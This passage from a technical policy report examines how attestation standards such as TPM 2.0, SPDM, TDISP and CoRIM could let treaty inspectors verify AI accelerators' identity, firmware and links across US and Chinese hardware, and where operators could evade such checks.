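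Germany also complained about the procedure. TCG had used a fast-track route for specifications written outside ISO, which Germany said left too little time to discuss a document much more complex than the 2009 edition. Germany added that nobody had held the required five-year review of that edition and that TCG had not properly considered critical comments. It also questioned TCG's right to submit specifications by this route.

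TCG's side of the argument is mostly missing from the record, and the comment sheet's column for replies is empty. Germany reports one of TCG's reasons, that the new structure would make it easier for corporate IT departments to manage computers remotely. Germany found this implausible, since those companies own the computers and could manage them as owners. ISO and IEC did keep the 2009 edition available through 2025 so that users could finish adapting the new edition to their own security and privacy goals. Germany's comments on SHA-1 seem to have had no effect, since the 2023 registry still classes the algorithm as "TCG Standard".

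These objections apply more strongly to governance features than to ordinary PCs. An inspector gains little from a location check that the owner can switch off unnoticed, or from anonymous attestation when the inspector needs to identify the chip. Some of the proposed features are therefore incompatible with full control by the owner. A specification could limit the conflict by leaving the owner in control of everything outside the governance feature and ensuring that the verifier can detect any attempt to disable it.

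Germany also suggested that standards bodies write profiles for particular kinds of computer, including at least one that restored the guarantees of the older TPM, and that laboratories certify products against a document explaining how the owner stays in control. A profile for accelerators could likewise set a minimum key length and list the mandatory commands. Without one, two makers could both comply with the specification and still offer an inspector quite different functions.

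The argument may soon return, because ISO/IEC's *Trusted platform module library* lists a third edition as in preparation. DIN, the German standards body, opened its own project on the draft in May 2026, according to its *Trusted platform module library*.

### New algorithms, and a 896-bit key broken

In March 2026 TCG published version 185 of TPM 2.0, which adds two post-quantum algorithms. ML-KEM is for endorsement keys, which give each TPM its permanent identity, and ML-DSA is for the keys that sign quotes. Older signature methods sign a short hash of a message, but ML-DSA takes in the whole message, so TCG had to create new commands for signing and checking as well as assign new identifying numbers. An algorithm is easy to add when it has the same inputs and outputs as an old one, as SM3 does with SHA-256, but a different kind of algorithm can require a new version of the specification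 and changes to the chips.

Two record factorizations in September made the security of RSA keys a more pressing subject. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. On 3 September Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, and broke a record that had stood since February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. The new record came from better engineering rather than a new mathematical method, since Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs.

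By the standard formula for this method's computing time, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. That suggests some 900 GPU-years, or about a month for a data centre with 10,000 similar GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard as an 896-bit one, which would take about 10¹² GPU-years. If all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips worked only on this, and each was as fast as the GPUs that Weis used, they would need around 50,000 years.

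So the September result does not threaten the 2,048-bit keys that the standard recommends, but nobody should trust a quote signed with a 1,024-bit key, which the standard still permits. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper still in November. Germany was right to want a firm minimum. Until the standard sets one, verifiers can protect themselves by rejecting short keys.

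The estimate for 2,048-bit keys assumes that attackers have no better method than the published ones, and that assumption weakened in December. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the details to the US government and did not publish them. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

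If Prince's advice is accurate, China's chips may be exposed too, because SM2 is an elliptic-curve method like ECDSA. A state that switches to SM2 no longer has to trust an American choice of algorithm, but the switch would not remove this exposure.

In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum algorithms in the new TPM version. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that using this attack on the real algorithms would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. However, the panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends that the move to post-quantum algorithms continue, and that designers combine algorithms based on different mathematics and make each one quick to replace.

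The December findings create a problem of trust, as well as an engineering problem, for a specification shared by the United States and China. The US government now has details of weaknesses that it has not made public. If American negotiators proposed keeping a particular algorithm, Chinese negotiators would have to wonder whether the Americans were relying on something China did not know. American negotiators would have the same suspicion if a Chinese laboratory made a similar discovery. Requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, with each side choosing one, would reduce this danger. Makers would have to build both kinds of identity key into the chip at the factory, because it would be hard to add a second one later that a distrustful verifier would accept.

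## SPDM: how a chip answers a challenge from a verifier

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines a common set of messages that verifiers and devices use for attestation. Unlike a TPM, it lets a verifier challenge a single component, such as an accelerator, a network card or a drive. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, publishes the specification. Chinese and American companies have already worked on it together. The contributors to DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) include engineers from Alibaba and Lenovo as well as from AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia.

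The verifier is usually in the same machine as the device, such as a server's main processor checking the cards plugged into it. Foreign inspectors would have to reach the device from outside. They could use DMTF's specification for sending SPDM messages over TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, or have the server relay the messages. The inspectors don't have to trust the server to relay messages honestly, as long as they choose the random numbers and check the signatures themselves.

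### One exchange, message by message

Suppose again that inspectors want to know whether an accelerator runs version 7 of its firmware. The names in capitals are SPDM messages.

1. The verifier sends GET_VERSION, and the device returns a list of the SPDM versions it supports. The verifier should choose the newest version that both support.
2. The verifier sends GET_CAPABILITIES. The device's reply shows whether it can supply certificates, answer a challenge and sign its measurements, and how much time it needs for cryptographic work.
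3. The verifier lists the algorithms it accepts in NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS. The device selects one for each purpose, such as hashing or signing, and returns its selection.
4. The verifier sends GET_DIGESTS and receives a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If it doesn't already have the chain it needs, it downloads it with GET_CERTIFICATE. It then checks that the chain leads to a root key it accepts. This excludes devices from unknown makers, but anyone can copy a certificate.
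5. The verifier sends CHALLENGE, which contains a fresh random number, and the device replies with a signature made with its private key. This stops impostors with a copied certificate and recordings of earlier replies.
6. The verifier sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with another fresh random number. The device returns its measurements in numbered blocks, with a signature over the request and the reply. If the accelerator has altered firmware, the server cannot replace its measurement with the one for version 7 without spoiling the signature.
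7. If the two sides want an encrypted session, they agree on keys with KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH. The device signs its part of the key exchange, so nobody in between can substitute a different key. Without a session, an attacker could let the genuine chip pass the check and then take over the conversation.

The first three steps have no signature of their own, so the device's answer to the challenge covers them retrospectively. The device signs a transcript, *T*, of the conversation so far:

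*T* = (all messages from steps 1 to 4) ‖ CHALLENGE ‖ (the reply without its signature)

Suppose the device supports versions 1.3 and 1.4, and an attacker on the network deletes "1.4" from its reply to keep the two sides from using post-quantum signatures. The device's transcript contains the original list but the verifier's contains the edited one, so the two versions of *T* differ and the signature check fails.

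This defence fails if the attacker can forge the older kind of signature, because the attacker can then sign the edited transcript too. A verifier is therefore only as safe as the weakest algorithm it accepts, and it has to remove an algorithm from its list once that algorithm is broken. It must also refuse to continue with a device that offers no signature, since an attacker could edit the capabilities in step 2 to hide the device's ability to sign.

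A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement. A capability flag indicates whether a device can recalculate measurements on request. A device without this capability may return values it calculated at its last restart. If someone altered the firmware in memory after that, the device could return a measurement of version 7 with a valid signature while running something else. It would make sense to require this capability for governance features.

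### Five versions, and the one that ISO adopted

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) summarises what each version added.

| Version | Main contents or additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Certificates, challenges and measurements |
| 1.1 | Encrypted sessions; a way for the device to authenticate the verifier |
| 1.2 | China's SM2, SM3 and SM4; certificates that a device issues to itself; transfer of long messages in pieces |
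| 1.3 (May 2023) | Notifications of events; several keys for one algorithm; a log of measurements |
| 1.4 (May 2025) | The post-quantum algorithms ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM; separate management of certificates for each signing algorithm |

The self-issued certificates in SPDM 1.2 suit layered roots of trust such as Caliptra. SPDM refers directly to China's national standards for the SM algorithms, so a Chinese engineer can check an implementation against the Chinese documents.

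The post-quantum additions are less balanced, because all three are US standards and the built-in list has no Chinese counterpart. DMTF (2025) described version 1.4 as aligned with a set of algorithms that the NSA recommends. SPDM also allows "extended" algorithms, which it identifies by a number from another body's registry, such as TCG's. A Chinese post-quantum algorithm could be added this way without a new SPDM version, but the chip and the verifier would both need software that supports it.

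In February 2026 SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) contains SPDM 1.3.1 and three companion specifications, so it includes the SM algorithms but none of the post-quantum ones. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the ISO project began in January 2025. That was four months before DMTF published version 1.4, which probably explains why the standard uses the older version.

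There is no public record of how China and the United States voted. Unlike TCG's announcement for TPM 2.0, DMTF's announcement and the standard's foreword do not name any countries. If the usual 75 per cent threshold (ISO, 2025) applied, the draft had wide support, but the result does not show that either country voted for it.

Whoever writes a governance specification would have to decide which edition to cite. National standards bodies have approved the ISO edition, and DMTF cannot change it alone, but the post-quantum algorithms are in the DMTF edition. A reasonable compromise would be to cite the ISO edition for the messages and list the newer algorithms in a profile. A device with version 1.4 can also communicate in version 1.3, but DMTF lets each maker decide whether to support older versions, so the profile would also need to specify whether that support is required.

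### A negotiation that fails

Suppose a Chinese verifier accepts only SM2 signatures with SM3 hashes, and the device it challenges is one of the network cards that NVIDIA (2025) documents. These cards use SPDM 1.1 and support one signature method, ECDSA on the American standard curve P-384, and one hash function, SHA-384.

| Purpose | The verifier accepts | The device supports | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
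| Signing | SM2 | ECDSA with P-384 | Nothing |
| Hashing | SM3 | SHA-384 | Nothing |

Under SPDM, the chip and the verifier can agree on algorithms only if their lists overlap. Here they don't, so the exchange fails in step 3. A verifier that requires version 1.2 or later would stop in step 1, because version 1.1 has no built-in way to name the SM algorithms.

The inspectors learn nothing they can rely on about the card's identity or firmware, even though nobody has cheated and both products follow the specification. An American verifier that accepted only P-384 would have the same problem with a Chinese accelerator that supported only SM2.

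Operators can also cause such a failure on purpose. DMTF's *SecurityPolicy.v1 0 2*, a settings format for managing servers, includes a list of prohibited SPDM versions and algorithms. The list has legitimate uses, such as refusing a broken algorithm, but an owner who wanted to avoid inspection could prohibit the algorithms that inspectors use and blame incompatibility. An agreement would therefore have to specify what happens after a failed negotiation, for example a deadline for repair and then a physical inspection.

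### What a profile with both sets would change

A profile could require every accelerator to support two complete sets of algorithms, P-384 with SHA-384 and SM2 with SM3. An American verifier would offer only the first set, and a Chinese verifier only the second. The device would select the set it was offered, and the exchange would continue to the certificates.

Two hash functions and two signature methods give four possible combinations. The profile should allow only the two that keep the American and Chinese families separate, because the documentation for DMTF's *libspdm*, an open library of SPDM code, advises against mixing them. This also halves the number of combinations that a laboratory has to test.

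The extra data is small, since an SM2 signature takes up 64 bytes and a P-384 signature 96. The larger costs are in manufacturing and laboratory review. DMTF notes that many devices support only one signing algorithm today. To support another, each chip, like a TPM that has to satisfy both countries, would need a second identity, a second set of reference values and more cryptographic code for reviewers to examine. These costs recur with each new chip design but seem small compared with the cost of developing an accelerator.

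SPDM 1.2 is enough to negotiate a signing algorithm, but version 1.4 makes it easier to maintain two sets of certificate chains by giving each algorithm its own bank of up to eight. In earlier versions, a verifier could access only the bank for the algorithm it had just negotiated.

The libspdm library already supports the SM algorithms as well as the American ones, and Nvidia's open-source Linux driver can include it. Developers can also compile it for LoongArch, the processor architecture of the Chinese company Loongson. libspdm relies on other libraries for the cryptography itself and comes with code to connect it to OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. The connecting code for OpenSSL lacks SM2 key exchange and SM4 encryption in the form that SPDM uses, and the code for Mbed TLS lacks the SM algorithms altogether. A team could therefore build SM2 attestation with the supplied code for OpenSSL but would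 have to write its own code for an encrypted SM session.

A profile with both sets of algorithms would not by itself give a verifier two signatures on one report, because version 1.4 cannot negotiate two algorithms for the same purpose in a single exchange. A verifier that wants protection in case one algorithm is secretly broken must therefore run the exchange twice, once with each set. A dishonest operator could then send the first challenge to one chip and the second to another. To prevent this, the profile could require both certificates to contain the same chip number, and each signed report to include a hash of the chip's other public key.

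The profile would also have to make most of SPDM compulsory. A device can comply with the specification if it answers the first three requests and handles errors and delays correctly. Certificates, challenges, measurements and sessions are optional, so two makers could both advertise SPDM support even if only one sells chips that can prove anything to an inspector.

### Where a governance report could go

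SPDM has no message for a location check or a workload report, but it has several places where one could fit.

The simplest option is a measurement block. A measurement in SPDM is usually a hash, but it can also be raw data. One existing block reports the device's debugging mode, and DMTF advises against trusting a device while it allows debugging access that could expose keys or change firmware. Another block could report whether a location check is switched on, or the largest number of chips that the accelerator may connect to. The verifier would receive this block in step 6, covered by the same signature as the firmware measurements. Measurement blocks work well for settings that rarely change but poorly for a running count of computation, especially on a device that recalculates its measurements only when it restarts.

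For anything more elaborate, SPDM has vendor-defined messages. Each starts with a short header that identifies who defined the contents. The header might contain the code for PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCI Express standard, followed by the number PCI-SIG has assigned to a company (0x10DE for Nvidia, 0x19E5 for Huawei). The company decides what comes after the header. If Nvidia and Huawei each designed their own workload report, a verifier would again need separate software for each.

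A standards body can define the contents instead. The header then contains only that body's code, and every maker uses the same format. PCI-SIG already uses SPDM's vendor-defined messages to carry TDISP, its protocol for attaching devices to protected virtual machines. DMTF's *Standards Body and Vendor Header Registry* (2025) has 12 codes, none of them for a Chinese standards body or a treaty organisation. An industry organisation can ask DMTF for a new code. A treaty body that did not want to depend on DMTF's consent could get an enterprise number from IANA, which assigns internet identifiers, and define its messages under that number.

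New messages would also need their own protection. The challenge signature covers a prescribed list of messages, which does not include a workload report sent later. An encrypted session would protect the report in transit and show the verifier that it came from the device. However, both ends of a session hold the same keys, so a third country could not tell whether the inspectors had made up the report themselves. To provide evidence that could settle a dispute between states, the report should contain its own signature and the inspectors' random number.

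Two newer functions could help with continuous monitoring and usage limits. Since version 1.3, a verifier can subscribe to events during a session, including a notice that a measurement has changed. Inspectors could then learn of a firmware update when it happened instead of at the next challenge. The owner could still cut the connection, in which case the inspectors would know only that contact had stopped. In December 2025, DMTF published an authorisation specification that lets a device check whether someone has permission to use a protected function. A licence system would need something like this to ensure that only the agreed authority could change a limit.

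Existing products may need new firmware before they can use any of these functions. The network cards described in NVIDIA's documentation can sign their measurements, but their list of supported commands doesn't include vendor-defined messages or key exchange.

### What a valid reply leaves open

According to DMTF, SPDM provides information for enforcing a security policy but does not set the policy. The verifier receives a hash and needs another source to identify the firmware it belongs to. Even matching the hash to a known version doesn't show that the firmware is harmless. DMTF strongly recommends a unique, well-generated key for each device, but the specification doesn't cover how to create or install keys.

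SPDM also does not verify where the chip is. A data centre could put an ordinary server in the rack under inspection and have it forward every message to a genuine accelerator in another country. The certificates, signatures and measurements would all be valid. An encrypted session would not reveal the forwarding, because the session would end at the distant chip.

SPDM's time limits are far too loose for a verifier to detect the detour by timing the replies. A device may take up to a tenth of a second to answer even a simple request such as GET_CAPABILITIES, and light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back in that time. For replies that involve cryptography, including the answer to a challenge, the device declares its own limit as a power of two in microseconds, so an exponent of 20 gives it about a second. A location check would need a separate, much faster exchange, though it could use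 the same identity key.

The chip's answer doesn't reveal what job it is running, just as it doesn't reveal where the chip is. Firmware measurements identify the software that operates the accelerator, which is the same whether the customer is forecasting the weather or training a model that an agreement prohibits.

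## TDISP: attaching an accelerator to a protected virtual machine

An accelerator can prove its identity through SPDM and still receive altered data. It connects to the server's main processor over a bus, usually PCI Express (PCIe), which the server's operator controls. When a customer rents a machine, the operator could copy the customer's model weights on their way to the accelerator or change the commands that follow. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) protects customers against both. PCI-SIG developed it over almost two years as an optional addition to the PCIe standard, according to *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023).

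TDISP extends confidential computing from the main processor to attached devices. Recent Intel and AMD processors can encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) using a key that the server's operator doesn't have. But this encryption also prevents the accelerator from reading the memory it needs to do its work.

Nvidia's current GPUs get around the problem with a staging buffer. The virtual machine encrypts its data with a key it shares with the GPU and copies the result to unprotected memory. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studied this scheme on Nvidia's H100 and found that some control information stayed unencrypted. An operator could use it to infer the type of some commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. With TDISP, hardware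 encrypts the traffic on the link and the accelerator reads the virtual machine's memory directly, so programmers no longer have to decide item by item what to protect.

### From identity check to working device

TDISP relies on two trusted security managers, one on the server and one on the accelerator. The operator's software passes messages between them but cannot read the messages or alter them undetected. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) describes the sequence.

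1. The server's security manager opens an encrypted SPDM session with the accelerator and collects its certificates and measurements.
2. Through the same session, it installs keys for PCIe's link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Hardware at each end encrypts the packets and detects any that someone has altered or replayed. Because the keys travel in the session from step 1, they reach only the accelerator that passed the identity check.
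3. The operator's software configures an interface, which may be the whole accelerator or a share of it. The server's security manager then tells the accelerator to lock that interface.
4. The virtual machine inspects the accelerator and the locked settings.
5. If the virtual machine accepts them, it starts the interface and can begin work.

The interface is always in one of four states.

| State | What the accelerator allows |
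|---|---|
| Unlocked | The operator can change settings, and ordinary virtual machines can use the interface without protection |
| Locked | Security settings are fixed, but nobody can use the protected memory yet |
| Running | The virtual machine and the accelerator can access each other's protected memory over the encrypted link |
| Error | The accelerator refuses all protected access and may start erasing the virtual machine's data |

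A stop request returns the interface to the unlocked state, and the accelerator must erase confidential data when it receives one.

Each packet on the encrypted link has a "T bit", which is 1 if the packet came from a protected environment. The accelerator applies this rule to requests for its protected memory:

allow = (state is running) ∧ (T = 1) ∧ (packet uses the assigned encrypted stream) ∧ (address is in the agreed range)

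The symbol ∧ means "and", so a request that fails any one of the four tests gets no data.

Locking freezes the settings that affect security, such as the addresses at which the accelerator's memory appears. The operator may still be able to send a command that changes one of these settings, but the interface then goes into the error state. For example, if an operator waits until the virtual machine has finished its checks and then moves the accelerator's memory to a different address to intercept data, the accelerator detects the change and stops serving the virtual machine. The attack interrupts the work but does not expose the data.

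The lock request can also prohibit firmware updates, but this is optional. Without the prohibition, some accelerators can change firmware while the interface stays in use. A governance profile should require either the prohibition or a fresh attestation after each update. Otherwise an owner could pass inspection with approved firmware and then install a version without the location check.

Before accepting the accelerator, the virtual machine checks the accelerator's certificates and measurements. It also reads a report on the locked interface to determine which parts of the accelerator's memory are protected. Like SPDM, TDISP doesn't set the policy for which devices to accept, so carelessly written software in the virtual machine can accept a device with outdated firmware.

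Several events besides a changed setting cause an error:

- a reset of the interface
- the end of the SPDM session
- a packet that fails the link's integrity check
- data corruption that the accelerator cannot repair
- a missing reply to one of the accelerator's own requests

The accelerator stops rather than sending an alarm, which an attacker on the bus could block or delay. The virtual machine usually detects this when every bit it reads from the accelerator is a one. It can then query the accelerator's state.

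### Processor support and Linux in 2026

The main processor also has to support TDISP. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, AMD's is SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), and Arm includes device assignment in its Confidential Compute Architecture. AMD runs the server's security manager on a small coprocessor, while Intel and Arm run it as software in a protected mode of the main processor. The accelerator's side of the protocol is the same for all three, so one compliant accelerator should work with any of them. Huawei has its own design, PCIPC.

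Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V developers are building a shared framework in Linux, the operating system on most AI servers. *PCI/TSM*, a patch series by an AMD engineer (Kardashevskiy, 2026), lists the framework's four phases: link encryption, locking and acceptance, direct access to protected memory, and device attestation.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. The server's security manager holds the keys instead of Linux. According to the request to include the code, *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, this is because the operator controls Linux, so a protected virtual machine needs something other than Linux to authenticate the device.

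The later phases were still in progress that spring. In late February Kardashevskiy submitted AMD's patches for locking and acceptance. In March Xu (2026) submitted Intel's patches for link encryption, aimed at Linux 7.1, and called that target "quite aggressive". In May maintainers accepted some groundwork by Gao (2026) into a development branch. Intel's specification for how a virtual machine requests these functions was still a draft in February (Intel, 2026).

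Nvidia's GPUs were not ready for TDISP either. Gu and colleagues note that the release notes for version 590 of Nvidia's driver list only staging buffers for Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid (June 2026) wrote in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware and driver support TDISP needs was not yet shipping for the Intel and Nvidia system they tested. The leading supplier's products would not have met a specification that required TDISP at that point.

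Chinese makers face two further obstacles. First, Intel's guide lists only US standard algorithms, such as ECDSA and AES. SPDM can negotiate Chinese algorithms instead, but link encryption runs in hardware at both ends, so adding the Chinese cipher SM4 would probably require new circuits in both the main processor and the accelerator. Second, the licence for AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) binds readers to US export rules, which may make the specification hard for Chinese engineers to use.

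Testing is more open. Intel publishes *tee io validator*, a program for checking devices, and DMTF's example code includes both sides of TDISP. A laboratory in either country could use these to test whether an accelerator follows the protocol, but not whether it has hidden functions.

### What protection costs in speed

There seem to be no published measurements of TDISP on an accelerator. Asad and Grunseid instead measured Nvidia's staging buffers on a server with an Intel processor and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each job on it with protection on and off.

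| Job | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU running a language model, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU running a language model, corrected software | About 1% |
| Eight GPUs running a large model, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs running a large model, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight GPUs training a model | 11 to 13% longer per step, or 24% with an 8-bit number format |

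Much of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test the software sent about 185 commands per step, so protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software that bundles commands avoids most of this delay. Copying data from the server to the GPU also slowed, from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test, but this matters little once the model is on the GPU.

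TDISP should reduce the copying overhead because it removes the staging buffer. It would not help much with training, where Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's own link. A developer who had to encrypt that traffic would need roughly 10% more GPUs to train at the same speed, and might well object.

### Protecting a tenant and inspecting one

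TDISP protects a data centre's tenant from its operator. Treaty inspectors want to learn about the tenant or the operator, and either may try to mislead them. In a government's own data centre, the two may be the same organisation.

The protocol is most useful to inspectors if they have approved the software in the protected virtual machine. Suppose inspectors and an operator agree on a monitoring program that records every job it sends to an accelerator. The main processor attests that this program is running, and the program uses TDISP to attach the accelerator. The operator can't alter the jobs in transit or secretly change the accelerator's locked settings. If the hardware works as specified, the record is good evidence of which jobs that virtual machine sent to the accelerator.

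But TDISP does not make the protected mode mandatory. The operator could run the monitored program, then return the accelerator to the unlocked state and train a prohibited model. To detect or prevent this, the accelerator would have to keep its own record of work done in every state or be unable to run workloads while unlocked.

Sharing an accelerator creates a similar gap. An accelerator can offer several interfaces to different virtual machines, and it must keep their data apart. A monitoring program attached to one interface therefore can't monitor activity on the others. A governance profile could close this gap by requiring the operator to assign the whole chip as a single interface.

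The encryption can also hinder inspectors. A cloud company can no longer examine a suspicious customer's data, and an inspector's probe on the bus would record only encrypted packets. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia disables detailed profiling of GPU programs in its protected mode, because the profiles could leak secrets. Inspectors would have to rely on reports from the tenant's software or from a feature in the chip.

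TDISP doesn't guarantee that the accelerator will keep working. A tenant would rather have an interruption than a leak, but an inspector can't tell from the error state alone whether the cause was a faulty cable or a deliberate disconnection. As with failed SPDM negotiations, an agreement would have to specify when interruptions lead to a physical inspection.

Physical attacks are a larger problem, as they are for Caliptra. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's scheme also excludes attackers who open a chip's package, partly because this is likely to destroy the chip. But a state with thousands of identical accelerators could ruin some while learning how to extract a key.

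Inspectors also have to trust more hardware, because a virtual machine's report about an accelerator depends on the main processor and its security manager. A Chinese inspector using this method on an American server would need evidence about the Intel or AMD processor as well as the Nvidia GPU.

A usage limit also needs a check in the other direction, in which the accelerator verifies that its server is allowed to use it. Under TDISP, the accelerator can authenticate the server or the virtual machine, but Intel's guide treats this as optional and specific to each use. The guide notes that a security manager written in software may not have a suitable certificate. A common governance specification would have to define that certificate and state who issues it.

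### Traffic that does not use PCIe

In a large training run, the accelerators constantly exchange results, and most of this traffic does not cross the PCIe link to the main processor. Nvidia's GPUs use NVLink. Huawei has its own link, UnifiedBus, and AMD is among the backers of UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. TDISP's packet rules apply to PCIe, so each of these links needs its own protection.

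Nvidia's protected mode for multiple H100s encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. An operator with access to the NVLink switches could read or alter the results the GPUs exchange. Blackwell added NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced the link's bandwidth by 11 to 18 per cent in direct transfers and made small writes from one GPU to another take about four times as long.

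Data sent between servers passes through network cards. Nvidia's protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so the data must go through the main processor's memory. If both devices supported TDISP, the virtual machine could accept both and let them exchange data directly. The data would still need separate encryption once it left the server.

TDISP also applies to devices that use Compute Express Link (CXL), a related standard for attaching memory and accelerators. CXL 3.1 added its own security protocol for memory attached directly to the processor. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP ECN* (2024) then added basic compatibility tests for that protocol.

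A governance specification could set the same requirements for all links so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The accelerator would report, in a signed SPDM measurement, which of its external links are on, whether each is encrypted, and which chip is at the other end. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei could meet this requirement without adopting each other's links. Without such a report, an inspector who monitored only the PCIe connection could see an accelerator doing an apparently modest job and not know that it was training a large model with dozens of others.

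## Who signs, who publishes the reference values and who verifies

An inspector who receives a valid SPDM reply still needs a certificate for the chip's key, a list of correct measurements and software to compare the reply with that list. For an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia can supply all three. If a maker that supplies all three belongs to the side under inspection, that side controls everything the check relies on, however good the protocol is.

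### Five roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has names for these jobs that apply to any maker's chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes five main roles.

| Role | Task | Who would do it for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The accelerator |
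| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs truthfully | Usually the maker, through the device certificate |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that approved firmware should produce | Usually the maker |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A state agency, a treaty body or the maker's cloud service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A government judging whether the other side has complied |

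One organisation can have several roles. Whoever runs the verifier usually also sets its policy, such as which firmware versions to accept, so two verifiers can reach different results from the same evidence.

A verifier keeps a store of public keys it trusts. If that store contains Huawei's root key, the verifier accepts every chip Huawei vouches for, including chips Huawei hasn't made yet. Birkholz and colleagues describe the narrower option of storing the keys of individual devices. Inspectors could register the keys of 10,000 accelerators on delivery and accept no others. Huawei could not get more chips accepted later, but it could still have kept copies of the 10,000 private keys.

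A relying party can get a verification result in two ways. In the "passport" model, the chip's owner obtains a signed result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. Either model lets each maker keep its own evidence format, and only the results need a common one. The passport model requires more trust because the United States might have to believe a result that a Chinese verifier signed. Rivals would probably prefer to receive the evidence and judge it themselves.

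### Common formats for claims and reference values

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an IETF standard from April 2025 by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a format for signed claims about a device. A short example in the standard contains a random number to show that the token is fresh, a permanent serial number, the maker's identifying number, and the software's name and version. Both the chip's evidence and the verifier's result can use the format. One token can contain others, so a server's token could include one for each accelerator.

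No claim in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is compulsory, and by default a receiver ignores claims it doesn't recognize. An accelerator could therefore send a valid token that leaves out the result of its location check. A governance profile would have to list the claims that every token must contain.

The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a file format for reference values and endorsements. Engineers from Nvidia, Huawei and Arm are among its authors. Draft 12 of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) came out on 1 November, during the IETF working group's last call for comments.

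A verifier that follows the draft records who made each claim. If an accelerator reports firmware hash *m*, the verifier first records *m* as the accelerator's claim. If a CoRIM signed by Nvidia also contains *m*, the verifier adds Nvidia as a second authority for it. A treaty could require a further authority, such as a Chinese agency, before the verifier accepts the firmware.

### Nvidia's reference files

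An analysis on the IETF's wiki from April 2025 goes through one of Nvidia's CoRIM files field by field. The file covers one firmware version for the ConnectX-7, a network card. It contains:

- the name of the signer, NVIDIA
- five reference values, one of them a short configuration setting and the other four SHA-512 hashes
- the web address of the signer's certificate, and a hash of that certificate

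The certificate is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039 and lists the addresses of Nvidia's services for checking whether Nvidia has revoked it. Its key uses an elliptic curve, so a 15-year validity period looks long given the December findings about such cryptography. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a three-level certificate chain that ends at an Nvidia root.

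Nvidia decides which measurements the file lists and, according to its documentation, includes only those that affect the device's security. A governance specification would have to add settings that matter to inspectors, such as whether a location check is on.

A common format hasn't yet made the files fully interchangeable. The entry for the reference values doesn't identify the product, so a general-purpose verifier has to infer the product from names elsewhere in the file. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes Nvidia's files as following draft 6 of CoRIM and lists CoRIM files only for network devices. In April 2025 the files for Nvidia's GPUs used an older format called SWID.

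Nvidia generates the GPU reference-value files when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. It signs these files and distributes them through a central service. Nvidia tells users that it collects their IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs for attestation, so inspectors who used the service could reveal to Nvidia which chips they were checking and when. The sample commands in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* also use a key from an Nvidia developer account, which Nvidia could presumably refuse or cancel.

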